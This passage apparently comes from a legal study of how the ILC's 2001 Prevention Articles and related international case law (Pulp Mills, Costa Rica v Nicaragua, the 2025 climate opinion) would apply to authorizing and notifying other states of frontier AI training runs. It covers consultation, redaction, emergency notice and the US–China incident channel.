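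### Runs by governments and armed forces

The Articles make no exception for governments' own training runs. Article 6 covers "any activity" within their scope, and the commentary to Article 8 refers to both the state's own planned activities and those of private entities. An army that trained a model to attack computer networks would need an assessment and prior authorization if the model might escape and disable hospitals abroad. Deliberately using the finished model in war would raise different legal questions.

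When a state conducts the training run itself, it is both applicant and licensing authority. The Articles do not require an independent regulator, but permission means little if the officer who wants the run also approves it. A government could give the decision to another ministry or to a body with security clearance. A partial precedent is the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The board can inspect sites and make recommendations, but it cannot license or close them, so an AI version would need more power to satisfy Article 6.

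Under Article 14, a state may withhold information vital to its national security from other states, including information in the risk assessment. It still has a duty to assess the risk and decide whether to authorize the training run before the run begins.

Belfield also explores a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than separate corporate or national projects. Under the Articles, the state hosting the data centre would have to authorize the run even if its allies had already approved it. Allies with jurisdiction over the project would have their own duties, which they could meet through one joint assessment, as long as some authority had the power to refuse authorization.

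## Notifying and consulting other states when almost every state is exposed

When the risk assessment for a training run indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin has to involve other governments before it decides whether to permit the run. The procedure, set out in Articles 8 to 14, 16, 17 and 19, suits a factory on a border river much better than a frontier model whose worst outcome could affect almost every country at once.

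### The procedure between two states

Suppose country A is considering a permit for a chlorine plant upstream of country B, and its assessment finds that a leak could poison B's drinking water. Under Article 8, A must notify B and send it the assessment and the technical information behind it, including A's own analysis of the risk as well as the raw data (paragraph 6 of the commentary to Article 8). A must then wait up to six months for B's reply before deciding on the permit. Before replying, B must inform those of its people who are exposed (paragraph 8 of the commentary to Article 13).

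Either country can ask for consultations under Article 9. They agree on a time frame and then look for preventive measures that both can accept, such as a second containment wall. The talks must be genuine, and for this the ILC relied on the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, in which the International Court of Justice held that negotiations are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

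The two countries should aim for an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists six factors:

- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm
- the importance of the activity to A, compared with the potential harm to B
- the risk to the environment, and the means of restoring it
- how far A and B are prepared to pay for prevention
- whether the activity remains economic after the cost of prevention, and whether A could carry it out elsewhere or in another way
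- the standards that B applies to its own comparable activities, and those in regional or international practice

The list is not exhaustive, and no factor has a fixed weight. If B offers to pay for extra protection, it may be reasonable to expect A to take more expensive measures.

If the talks fail, A may still approve the plant, but it must take B's interests into account. The ILC recalled the Lake Lanoux tribunal's warning that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. If A needed B's agreement, B would in effect have a veto (paragraph 10 of the commentary to Article 9).

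Article 11 applies if A never notified B. B can ask A to notify it if B has reasonable grounds to believe that it is at risk, and B must document those grounds. A then takes what the ILC called a "second look" and, if it still sees no duty to notify, gives documented reasons. If B is not satisfied, the two countries consult. If B requests it during those talks, A must take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

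Once the plant is running, both countries exchange relevant information. A prepares contingency plans and warns B of any emergency. If they disagree about what the Articles require and have not agreed within six months on how to resolve the dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission under Article 19. Each country nominates one member, and those two choose a chair of another nationality. The countries must consider the commission's findings in good faith but are not bound by them.

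### A procedure designed for a few states

In paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 12, the International Law Commission wrote that the activities it had in mind were "most likely to involve a few States", which could exchange information directly. It also assumed that states would normally give notice through diplomatic channels. Its June 2001 draft added that a state could notify another through a third state if the two had no diplomatic relations, but the final commentary leaves this out. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Iran or North Korea, so it would have to find its own way to notify them.

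The definition of transboundary harm also depends on there being identifiable victims. The ILC based Article 3 on a principle from the 1972 Stockholm Declaration that protects other states and "areas beyond the limits of national jurisdiction", such as the high seas. Article 2(c), however, covers only harm in places under a state's jurisdiction or control. It covers harm to a state's oil platform on the high seas, but not harm to the sea around it.

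This exclusion matters less for AI than for ocean pollution. Almost all power grids, hospitals and waterworks are on some state's territory, and a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. A worldwide AI disaster would therefore count as transboundary harm in every other country. But the Articles would handle it as many separate relationships between the state of origin and each affected state.

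The text of the Prevention Articles does not support limiting their notification procedure to risks that affect only a few neighbouring states. Article 2(e) refers to the "State or States" at risk, and paragraph 8 of the commentary to Article 8 covers cases where the state of origin cannot identify all of them beforehand. The ILC also suggested using international organizations when information might affect a large number of states, but it did not work out a procedure for such cases.

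### Which governments to notify

If a model could spread across the internet and disable power systems everywhere, all 193 members of the United Nations would be exposed to the same danger, and the state of origin might have to notify the other 192.

It is less clear whom to notify if the disaster would strike only one country and nobody can predict which. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying one foreign country's power grid. If every country is equally exposed, the chance for each is about 1 in 192,000. If the risk to each country had to reach the threshold separately, the state of origin might not have to notify anyone, even though the run as a whole was dangerous.

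The threshold is better read as applying to the whole activity rather than to each state separately. Article 2(a) defines the risk of causing transboundary harm without dividing it between countries, and Article 2(e) then identifies the places where that risk exists. The ILC did not discuss this case, so this reading is an inference. If the threshold applied to each state separately, a dangerous activity could fall below it because its risk was spread across many states.

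### The six-month wait and the pace of AI

If a state had to consult 192 others rather than one neighbour, the six-month maximum would become the normal wait, because the wait would last until the slowest one replied. Even if each state had a 98% chance of replying within a month, and their replies were independent, the chance that all would do so would be only about 2% (0.98^192).

AI can change considerably in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person five hours. The model may finish much sooner, and the figure does not mean that it can work reliably for five hours. The tasks are mostly in software.

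At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month notice period. If the licensing authority had already spent two months evaluating the assessment, the total increase over the eight months would be about 4.7-fold.

These multiples are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that METR had fewer very long tasks to test and often had to estimate how long people would take to do them. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so a six-month wait would have covered slightly less than one doubling. A threefold rise in time horizon doesn't mean three times the danger, since danger also depends on what the model can access.

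The information in the file can go out of date during the wait, even though the planned model gets no more capable, because nobody has trained it yet. An assessment that describes the model as far ahead of its competitors may be wrong six months later, and by then the developer may want to use better training methods. If those methods amounted to a major change, the government would need a new assessment and might have to send a second round of notices.

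Developers in a state that followed the six-month wait could also fall behind those in a state that ignored it, so every state of origin has a reason to conclude that its own runs carry no significant risk. But rapid progress also makes notice more valuable. Electricity companies and hospitals abroad need time to repair weaknesses in their systems, and their governments cannot give them that time if they learn of a model only when it escapes.

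Article 8 refers to a period "not exceeding six months", which allows a shorter one. The Espoo Convention requires the notice to indicate a reasonable time for reply. A state of origin could try to do the same by asking for replies within 30 days. But under paragraph 9 of the commentary to Article 8, the period should allow the other states to evaluate the data and reach their own conclusions. Few governments could do that for a frontier training run in 30 days without help.

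### Sending the file to a rival

China and the United States would each be among the states likely to be affected by a dangerous training run in the other, so each would have to give the other a file on its most advanced models. The plans for a chlorine plant would give a neighbour little advantage, but a file on a frontier run might describe training methods that a competitor could copy. It might also describe security weaknesses, which would help someone steal the weights and so increase the risk that notification was meant to reduce.

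Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold industrial secrets and intellectual property, as well as national security information. The International Law Commission called this a "narrow exception". The state must still provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. For frontier AI, the exception could cover most of what the state would otherwise have to share, because test results and forecasts of a model's abilities are commercially valuable as well as being evidence of danger.

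METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what would remain of a notification after redaction. Anthropic gave METR access to non-public information and kept the right to redact it from the published report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers move faster. A foreign government that received a similarly redacted notification would be unable to check its conclusions.

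In the same assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A state of origin could partly remedy the problem by attaching a similar table to its notice. Article 14 does not expressly require one, but it would be good evidence that the state was cooperating in good faith.

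Rival states have also agreed to exchange notices that reveal little. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of their long-range ballistic missiles. Each notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area, but nothing about the missile's design. A comparable notice for AI could give a training run's start date, its approximate compute, whether the model would have access to outside systems, and an emergency contact. This would help other governments prepare, but would not give them enough information to propose preventive measures under Article 9.

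### Weighing one state's gain against many states' losses

Under Article 10, states compare an activity's advantages for the state of origin with the potential harm to "the State likely to be affected". The ILC drew on a 1927 German case in which Württemberg and Prussia opposed Baden over water that sinks underground from the bed of the Danube. The court weighed the advantage to one side against the injury to the other.

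That method can give the wrong answer if a state of origin applies it to one country at a time. Suppose a training run would bring the state of origin a gain of 100 and impose an expected loss of 2 on each of 192 other states. Every separate consultation would weigh 100 against 2 and favour the run, even though the total loss would be 384. Article 10 allows the states to count the total, because it requires them to consider "all relevant factors and circumstances", and Article 9 does not prevent them from consulting jointly. But the text does not expressly require them to do either, and a government that wanted the run to proceed would prefer separate talks.

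The calculation could also understate the benefits, because Article 10 mentions only advantages for the state of origin, and a model that speeds up drug research could help patients everywhere. The states may take such benefits into account, since the list of factors is open. Countries without frontier developers would then have good reason to ask whether their hospitals and companies would have access to the model.

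Another difference from an ordinary border dispute is that the state of origin's own people share the risk. The Trail smelter's fumes drifted from Canada into the United States, while the profits stayed in Canada. A worldwide AI disaster would kill people in the state of origin too, so its government already has a domestic reason to be careful.

That reason is not sufficient. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If harm fell evenly on everyone and all the benefits stayed at home, an American government that counted only its own residents would approve any training run whose benefits exceeded about 4% of the total expected harm. For China, the figure would be about 17%. In practice the benefits spread more widely, but the rest of the world would still bear most of the danger without a say in the domestic decision.

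Two other factors in Article 10 are also hard to apply to frontier training. One is whether the activity could be carried out elsewhere. Moving a chlorine plant away from the border protects the neighbouring state, but moving a training run to another data centre does little if the model can reach the same systems from there. The other is the standards that an affected state applies to its own comparable activities. This factor is relevant between the United States and China, since each could answer the other's objection by pointing to the other's practice, but most other countries have no frontier training to compare.

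### Suspensions, fact-finding and emergencies

Under Article 11, any state with documented grounds for concern could ask for consultations and a suspension. If 192 states did so one after another and each obtained a two-week suspension, training would stop for more than seven years. The state of origin can refuse such a sequence because Article 11 provides for suspension only "where appropriate" and for a "reasonable period". A single joint consultation with one suspension would be more sensible. In practice, there might be too few requests, because most states know too little about unreleased models to document a concern.

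The rules on fact-finding could produce a commission of 385 people. If several states on one side cannot agree on a common member, each nominates its own, and the other side may nominate an equal number. With 192 states against one, the commission could have 192 members from each side and a chair. If the state of origin refused to nominate anyone within three months, however, any other party could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a commission of one. A single expert with technical staff would probably do the job better, but would still need the state of origin's cooperation to inspect a data centre there.

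Emergency notice is the most important kind of notice and must also be the fastest. Under Article 17, the state of origin must warn the states likely to be affected "without delay", which the ILC defined as immediately upon learning of the emergency. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. A model that spread at a similar speed would reach other countries before the state of origin could warn them through ordinary diplomatic channels.

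Governments would therefore need to prepare the warning beforehand. Article 16 requires contingency plans, and its commentary recommends early warning systems and national points of contact. Governments would also depend on the developer to tell them about the emergency, and the developer may not recognize it at first, as OpenAI did not after the Hugging Face break-in.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, proposes a common definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. The definition would cover the theft of weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and a significant loss of control, among other events. Such a definition would be useful because Article 17 does not define an emergency. Seventy-two hours may be a workable outer limit for a company's full report to its own government,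 but a government that already knows a model is attacking systems abroad must warn the other states at once.

### Notice through an international organization

One organization could send a notice to every government, collect their questions and arrange a joint consultation. Article 4 requires the states concerned to seek help from competent international organizations "as necessary". The commentary to Article 12 mentions such organizations as a way to share information that affects many states, but that article applies only once an activity is under way. To give notice before a training run, states could rely on the commentary to Article 8, which leaves them free to decide how to inform one another.

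States could base AI notification on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which a state can notify others directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The International Law Commission listed the information the treaty requires, including the time and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the predicted behaviour of the radioactive release. A notice about an AI model could similarly describe which systems it had reached, how it was spreading and how to block it.

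An organization's specialists could also examine the full file at a secure site and tell all governments whether the summary was accurate. A poor country would then not need its own AI laboratory to check the summary, and a rival would not receive the training methods. The state of origin would have to trust the organization's staff not to leak those methods.

No existing organization clearly has this job. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to assess research, not to receive confidential files on planned training runs. Under paragraph 5 of the commentary to Article 4, organizations can help only as their constitutions allow, and the Articles do not oblige them to respond to a request. States would have to give an organization a new mandate. It could then replace 192 separate deliveries and much of the technical review, but the state of origin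 would still have to decide on the permit. The organization also could not waive another state's right to reply or request consultations without that state's consent.

### The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution

The Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a private association of international lawyers, adopted the *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* at Rabat in August 2025. The rules deal with the kind of harm that Article 2(c) leaves out, but the Institute's resolutions do not bind states.

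The resolution adapts the duty of prevention to a danger shared by everyone. A state must assess a proposed activity when there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm. If the assessment indicates a risk to the areas it covers, the state must take timely steps to notify all other states, including through competent international organizations. States must also consult one another and, if the harm may be serious or irreversible, discuss precautionary measures.

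This would be a better template for notice of a frontier training run than a list of neighbours. But the resolution covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, so most AI disasters would fall outside it. It defines the environment as natural elements such as water, air and wildlife. It could cover an AI model that caused oil tankers to spill their cargo in mid-ocean, but not one that shut down hospitals on land.

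It also has no equivalent of the six-month wait. It requires notice and consultation to be timely but does not expressly stop a government from deciding before other states have replied. States could borrow its method of notifying everyone, but they would still need a rule on how long the state of origin must wait.

### Duties owed to all states

The Institute of International Law also described the duties in its resolution as obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Any state can invoke another's responsibility for breaching such a duty, even if it has not been harmed itself. The International Court of Justice took the same view of duties to protect the climate system in its 2025 advisory opinion. The ILC's own work on such obligations is at an early stage, since it took up the topic in July 2026.

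For AI, this approach would help most when it is unclear who the victims would be. If a model might destroy one country's power grid, but no one knows which country's, any government could object without showing that its own country was the likely target. The approach would also let a wealthy state with AI experts raise a concern on behalf of countries that have no such experts.

Letting any state complain would add less for a training run that endangers every country, because each state is already likely to be affected and has its own rights under Articles 8 to 12. Too many states would then have the same rights, and letting any of them complain does not decide who receives the confidential file or who speaks for the group. The approach could remove the need to identify a particular victim, but states would still need a procedure for notice and consultation.

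### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, have begun to set up direct communication on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. In a fact sheet published late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement from China's State Council.

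The channel could serve much of the purpose of Article 17 between the two countries, and would give each the kind of point of contact that the commentary to Article 16 recommends. It is also better suited to secrecy than a notice to 192 governments, since a government can warn that a model has escaped without explaining how it was trained. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If the two governments do not define which incidents qualify, either could decide that one like the incident at Hugging Face does not.

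The dialogue could host the consultations that Article 9 requires, but a general exchange of views on AI is not a consultation about a particular training run. Neither government has publicly promised to send the other a risk assessment or to delay a permit while it waits for a reply. The 1988 missile agreement suggests that they could notify each other briefly before the largest runs without revealing much. The other 191 members of the United Nations are not part of the dialogue, so they would still depend on separate notice from the state of origin unless Washington and Beijing agreed to pass warnings on.

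## Which parts of the Articles bind states today

Because the Prevention Articles are not a treaty, their duties of assessment, authorization and notice bind a state of origin only as far as they are also customary international law. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). International courts have treated some of the duties in the Articles as custom, but other duties have little support outside the text.

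### Codification and progressive development

States are already bound by any rule in the Articles that codifies existing law. Rules that the ILC proposed in order to develop the law bind states only once they put them in a treaty or adopt them in practice and accept them as law. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) notes that the ILC often indicates whether it is codifying or developing the law. The 2001 commentary does not do this for each of the 19 articles, so lawyers have to check each one against state practice and court decisions.

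In 2022, the International Court of Justice considered whether one ILC-drafted provision was custom, in a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala river. Chile relied on a provision of the 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, which began as an ILC draft. It requires states to exchange information and consult about the possible effects of planned measures, whether or not significant harm is likely. The Court found no general practice or *opinio juris* supporting the provision and declined to treat it as custom. A provision is therefore not custom merely because the ILC drafted it, even if states later put it in a treaty.

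A proposed rule can also become customary law later. Pemmaraju cites a scholar who in 1987 described the requirement of impact assessment as "a progressive trend in international law". In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that general international law required impact assessment for some industrial projects.

### A convention that states have not negotiated

Article 23 of the ILC's statute lets it recommend that the UN General Assembly take no action, take note of its report or adopt it, commend the draft to states as the basis for a treaty, or call a conference to conclude one. In 2001 the ILC recommended a convention based on the Articles, but the General Assembly only took note of them that December. In 2007 the Assembly annexed the text to a resolution and commended it to governments, asking them to consider it, but did not accept it as law.

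The UN General Assembly returned to the subject every three years until 2022. That October, its draft resolution *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commended the Articles "once again" and left any future action open. It invited governments to comment on a possible convention and to report how they applied the Articles in practice. It scheduled the next discussion for the session that opens in September 2027, with none scheduled for 2025.

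The General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions, held its most recent scheduled debate on the Articles on 19 October 2022. In *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, Bigge (2022) described the Articles as "positive, innovative steps" designed to encourage action in specific contexts, not to form the basis of a global treaty. The word "innovative" suggests that the United States considers at least part of the text new law. In *AOSIS Sixth Committee Statement on Transboundary Harm*, Challenger (2022), speaking for 39 small island states that are especially exposed to harm from elsewhere, noted that states had not yet decided to draft a convention.

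The debate took place six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the draft resolution doesn't mention any particular technology. The 2027 session will be the first scheduled discussion since frontier AI became a major concern for governments. A state that wanted the Articles to cover AI training could say so then, or earlier in written comments.

The Articles may have legal force even though states have put off deciding on a convention, and courts have settled part of the question of whether they do. The General Assembly has treated the ILC's articles on state responsibility in much the same way, and courts regularly apply many of those articles as custom. The Assembly has also asked the UN Secretary-General to compile court decisions that refer to the Prevention Articles. In *CANZ Statement*, Russell (2022) thanked the UN's staff on behalf of Australia, Canada and New Zealand for that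 work.

### Pulp Mills (2010)

Argentina disputed Uruguay's authorization of two mills, only one of which was built, and asked the International Court of Justice to order Uruguay to dismantle it. The Court refused because Argentina had proved a breach of procedural duties but not unlawful pollution. It treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy.

Most of the judgment applied a 1975 treaty between the two countries, but two passages rest on general international law. The Court described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state must exercise on its territory. For this it relied on its own earlier decisions, including the Corfu Channel case, not on the Articles. It also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity might cause significant harm across a border, especially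 to a shared resource.

The Court considered the Articles directly on one point, when Argentina cited Article 13, on informing the public, to support a duty to consult the people whom the mills might affect. The Court held that neither Article 13 nor the other texts Argentina cited created such a duty for the two countries. Therefore, although Article 13 calls for consultation, it does not by itself legally oblige a government to consult the public abroad before approving a frontier training run.

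The case also shows that waiting periods usually come from treaties. Under the 1975 treaty, Argentina had 180 days to respond to a planned project, almost the same as the six months in Article 8. The Court enforced the treaty's procedure and did not suggest that general international law contained a similar period.

### The Seabed Disputes Chamber (2011)

The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, relied on the Articles more openly. Nauru had sponsored a company that wanted to explore for minerals in the deep seabed outside any country's jurisdiction, which private companies can do under the law of the sea only if a state sponsors them. Nauru feared that an accident could cost it more than it could pay. The international authority that administers the seabed asked the chamber what responsibilities sponsoring states had.

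The chamber advised that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to make the company obey the rules, but need not guarantee that it will. It explained this standard by quoting paragraph 7 of the ILC's commentary to Article 3. It added that states must be more careful with riskier activities, and that precautions that were once sufficient may become inadequate as knowledge advances. For AI, this means a government could not defend its supervision of a 2027 training run by showing that the same checks had been adequate in 2023.

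The chamber said that due diligence also includes precaution. Pemmaraju recounts that this applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a sponsor that disregards them fails in its duty. This would help a state that asked for safeguards on a training run but could not prove how dangerous the run was. But the chamber was interpreting the rules for seabed mining, and it is less certain that general custom includes precaution to the same extent.

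The chamber also held that developing countries generally have the same responsibilities as rich ones, partly because companies might otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience" with weak rules. The same concern would arise if countries competed to host AI data centres. The chamber did allow some duties, including precaution, to depend on a country's capabilities.

The advisory opinion provided no remedy against anyone. The chamber said a sponsoring state would be liable for damage only if someone proved that the state's failure to meet its duty caused the damage. If the state failed in its duty but no damage occurred, customary law would determine the consequences.

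### Costa Rica and Nicaragua (2015)

In 2015, the International Court of Justice applied the rule on assessment without relying on a treaty. Costa Rica had built a road about 160 kilometres long near its border with Nicaragua, much of it beside the San Juan River. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the river and cut channels through a disputed wetland.

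The Court held that the duty to assess extends beyond industrial projects. Before starting an activity that could harm another country's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state in good faith where needed to decide on preventive measures. These steps closely match Articles 7 to 9, but the Court based them on Pulp Mills and due diligence, without relying on the Articles.

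The Court found against Costa Rica without proof of significant harm. This was a clear change from Quentin-Baxter's proposal, at the beginning of the ILC's work, that failing to take a preventive step should not by itself give another state a right of action. The remedy was again a declaration. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000, but for violating Costa Rica's territory, not for failing to prevent harm. About $120,000 of that was for environmental damage in the wetland, and most of the rest was for Costa Rica's expenses.

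Costa Rica argued that the entry of Nicaraguan forces into the wetland created an emergency that justified skipping the assessment. The Court rejected this, partly because the road would take years to finish and most of it was far from the disputed area. A government could similarly argue that competition with a rival left no time to assess an AI training run. Under the Court's reasoning, it would probably have to show how that particular run responded to an immediate emergency.

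The judgment supports the duty to notify less strongly than the duty to assess. The Court stated the duty to notify clearly but did not find either country in breach of it. The Court did not examine whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment. Nicaragua had no duty to notify Costa Rica of the dredging, because the dredging did not create a risk of significant harm.

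### The climate opinion (July 2025)

In 2023, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. In its unanimous opinion, the Court derived the duty to prevent harm to the climate from its own earlier decisions, so that duty does not depend on the Articles. The opinion is not binding and the Court ordered no remedy, but a state that breached the duties described in it would be responsible under international law.

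*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, explains the standard the Court applied. States must take appropriate measures in light of scientific information, international standards and their own capabilities, and must enforce those measures. The Court called the standard "stringent". It also advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private companies. This point matters for AI because private companies do most frontier training.

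Ridings says some people had regarded due diligence as "soft law" because its flexibility seemed to leave each state free to decide. Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, similarly thinks the Court turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. But Ridings points out that the Court and the law of the sea tribunal, in 2024, both called the standard "stringent" without explaining what that requires beyond an ordinary standard. A government therefore could not yet use the Court's opinion to determine how many safety tests a training run needs.

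The Court also held that the duty of prevention covers global environmental concerns as well as direct harm from one country to its neighbour. Many countries' emissions together cause climate change, but each country can still be responsible for its own failure to act. A state seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that failure and its own loss.

A single AI model could endanger every country, and investigators might be able to trace the damage to one developer, so the source would be easier to identify than with climate change. But the evidence of the risk is much weaker. The Court could rely on the UN climate panel's reports, which governments approve, whereas experts still disagree widely about the danger from AI. The opinion supports applying the duty of prevention to a danger that every country faces, but it doesn't make an uncertain danger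 easier to prove.

### Whether the duty extends beyond the environment

All four decisions concern the environment. If a model shut down a foreign power grid and hospital patients died, most people would not call the deaths environmental damage. The Articles also cover harm to people and property, but a state relying on custom would have to show that custom does too.

The older cases help that state. Albania's duty in the Corfu Channel case protected ships and their crews, and the International Court of Justice based it on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. In Pulp Mills the Court traced prevention to that obligation before it mentioned damage to "the environment of another State". In 1996 it had also described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". It would therefore be odd if international law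 required a government to prevent a pulp mill from harming fish in another state, but did not require it to prevent a model from harming patients there.

State practice on cyberattacks suggests the opposite. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that a group of government experts agreed in 2015 on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through computer networks. Some states think a binding rule also exists, but others disagree, and states have not settled what knowledge or level of harm such a rule would require.

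The cyber norm would also require less of a government than the Articles do. According to UNIDIR, the norm applies only if a state knows of the wrongful activity or has received notice of it in good faith, and the experts did not expect states to monitor all computer activity on their territory. Under the Articles, a government must look for hazardous activities. The norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, a term that fits a deliberate attack better than a model that escapes from a test without anyone ordering it to.

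Customary law probably requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant physical harm to people abroad, whether or not the harm passes through the environment. Corfu Channel supports this where the government knows of the danger. The duty to carry out a formal assessment may not extend that far, because the Court has applied it only to environmental risks. In a lecture, Ridings asked more broadly whether the climate opinion had made possible a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had treated due diligence only as a standard attached to other duties.

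### Pemmaraju's claim that the principles are custom

In 2023, Pemmaraju, the special rapporteur who completed the Articles, wrote that their principles "have since been considered as part of customary international law" because courts had confirmed their components. He listed due diligence, prior authorization based on an assessment, and cooperation with the states at risk, including informing and consulting them. He knows the text unusually well but also has an interest in its success. Despite that interest, he described these duties as the standard of care for environmental matters, and treated cyberattacks as a possible later extension.

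Scholars had doubted such claims long before. Daniel Bodansky argued in 1995 that pollution crosses borders so routinely that the duty to prevent it reflects what governments say more than what they do. In 2002, John Knox argued that agreements on cross-border assessment mostly extend domestic procedures to foreigners and do not enforce a general ban on transboundary harm. If he was right, the agreements are weaker evidence of a customary duty to assess, because states could have signed them without believing that general law required them to assess.

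The later judgments resolve much of this criticism, but they also prompted a new version of it. In Pulp Mills, the Court said that states widely accept impact assessment, but it did not survey their practice in detail. In 2015, Judge Joan Donoghue accepted that states owe due diligence but doubted that state practice supported specific rules about how they must carry it out. On this view, a state might sometimes meet its duty without following the exact sequence of assessment, notice and consultation.

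The climate proceedings provide better evidence of what states believe. Ridings notes that many governments' written statements were fairly close to the Court's opinion. Those statements are good evidence of *opinio juris* on environmental prevention. However, governments do not always act on what they argue in court, and their statements concerned emissions, not computing.

Pemmaraju's claim is therefore convincing for due diligence and environmental assessment, and fairly strong for notice and consultation. It is weakest for prior authorization, because none of the four decisions found a state in breach for lacking a permit system. But the Court required Costa Rica to assess the risk before building the road. When a private company plans the activity, its government cannot reliably meet that duty without some legal power to delay or stop the activity. Customary law therefore probably requires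 government control before a dangerous training run starts, but gives governments more freedom than Article 6 does in how they exercise it. A rule that let officials object within a set period might be enough.

### The ILC's new work on due diligence

The ILC is now studying due diligence as a separate topic, which it added to its programme in May 2025. It appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur. The first report, dated March 2026, covers the history of the concept since the late nineteenth century and the questions the project should examine, according to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026). According to UNIDIR, Ridings proposes to identify elements common to all of international law and to special fields, possibly including computer networks.

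The ILC debated Ridings's report from 30 June to 7 July 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). On 28 July it adopted the chapter on due diligence for its annual report, which it issued in September. AI does not appear in the official outline of Ridings's report. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the ILC, also did not include it when he listed the fields the report surveys: environmental, human rights, humanitarian and cyberspace law.

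Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) warned the ILC of two ways the new project could go wrong. Treating due diligence, prevention and the no-harm rule as the same thing might reduce due diligence to what the 2001 Articles already contain. If the project instead gave due diligence a wider scope and a lower threshold of harm, as several states had argued in the climate proceedings, it would have to explain how the new text built on the Articles "without undermining their authority".

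The second possibility would help a state worried about AI. A general duty covering more than environmental harm could apply to a model that disabled a hospital, and a lower threshold might cover damage too minor to fall under the Articles. But a new text could also create confusion if it made states responsible for small harms that the ILC deliberately left out in 2001. A government might then have one set of duties under the Articles and a broader, vaguer set under the new text.

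Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as the general foundation, prevention as its more detailed form in environmental law, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state had complied with prevention. This separation would make the law clearer, but it would tie impact assessment and the threshold of significant harm to environmental law. A state worried about a non-environmental danger from AI could then rely on the general no-harm rule but would have a weaker claim to a formal assessment.

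He also asked the ILC to examine what a state "ought to have known", and suggested that better technology increases what a state is expected to know. If the ILC adopted that approach, a government with its own AI evaluators would find it harder to claim that it didn't know a run was dangerous. The project is at an early stage. Oyarzábal noted that the International Law Association, a private body, had ended its own study of due diligence because it lacked a workable method for comparing different fields. Until states accept a result, the new work can help courts interpret existing duties but cannot impose new ones.

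### The duties that a state could be held to

The table assumes that the Articles cover frontier training, and sorts their main duties by how much support they have in general law. The conclusions in the last column are inferences from the decisions, since no international court has ruled on AI training.

| Duty | Support outside the Articles | Binding today? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm through due diligence (Article 3) | Corfu Channel and all four later decisions | Yes for environmental harm; probably for other physical harm |
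| Assess the risk beforehand (Article 7) | Pulp Mills, the seabed opinion and the 2015 judgment | Yes for environmental harm; arguable for other physical harm |
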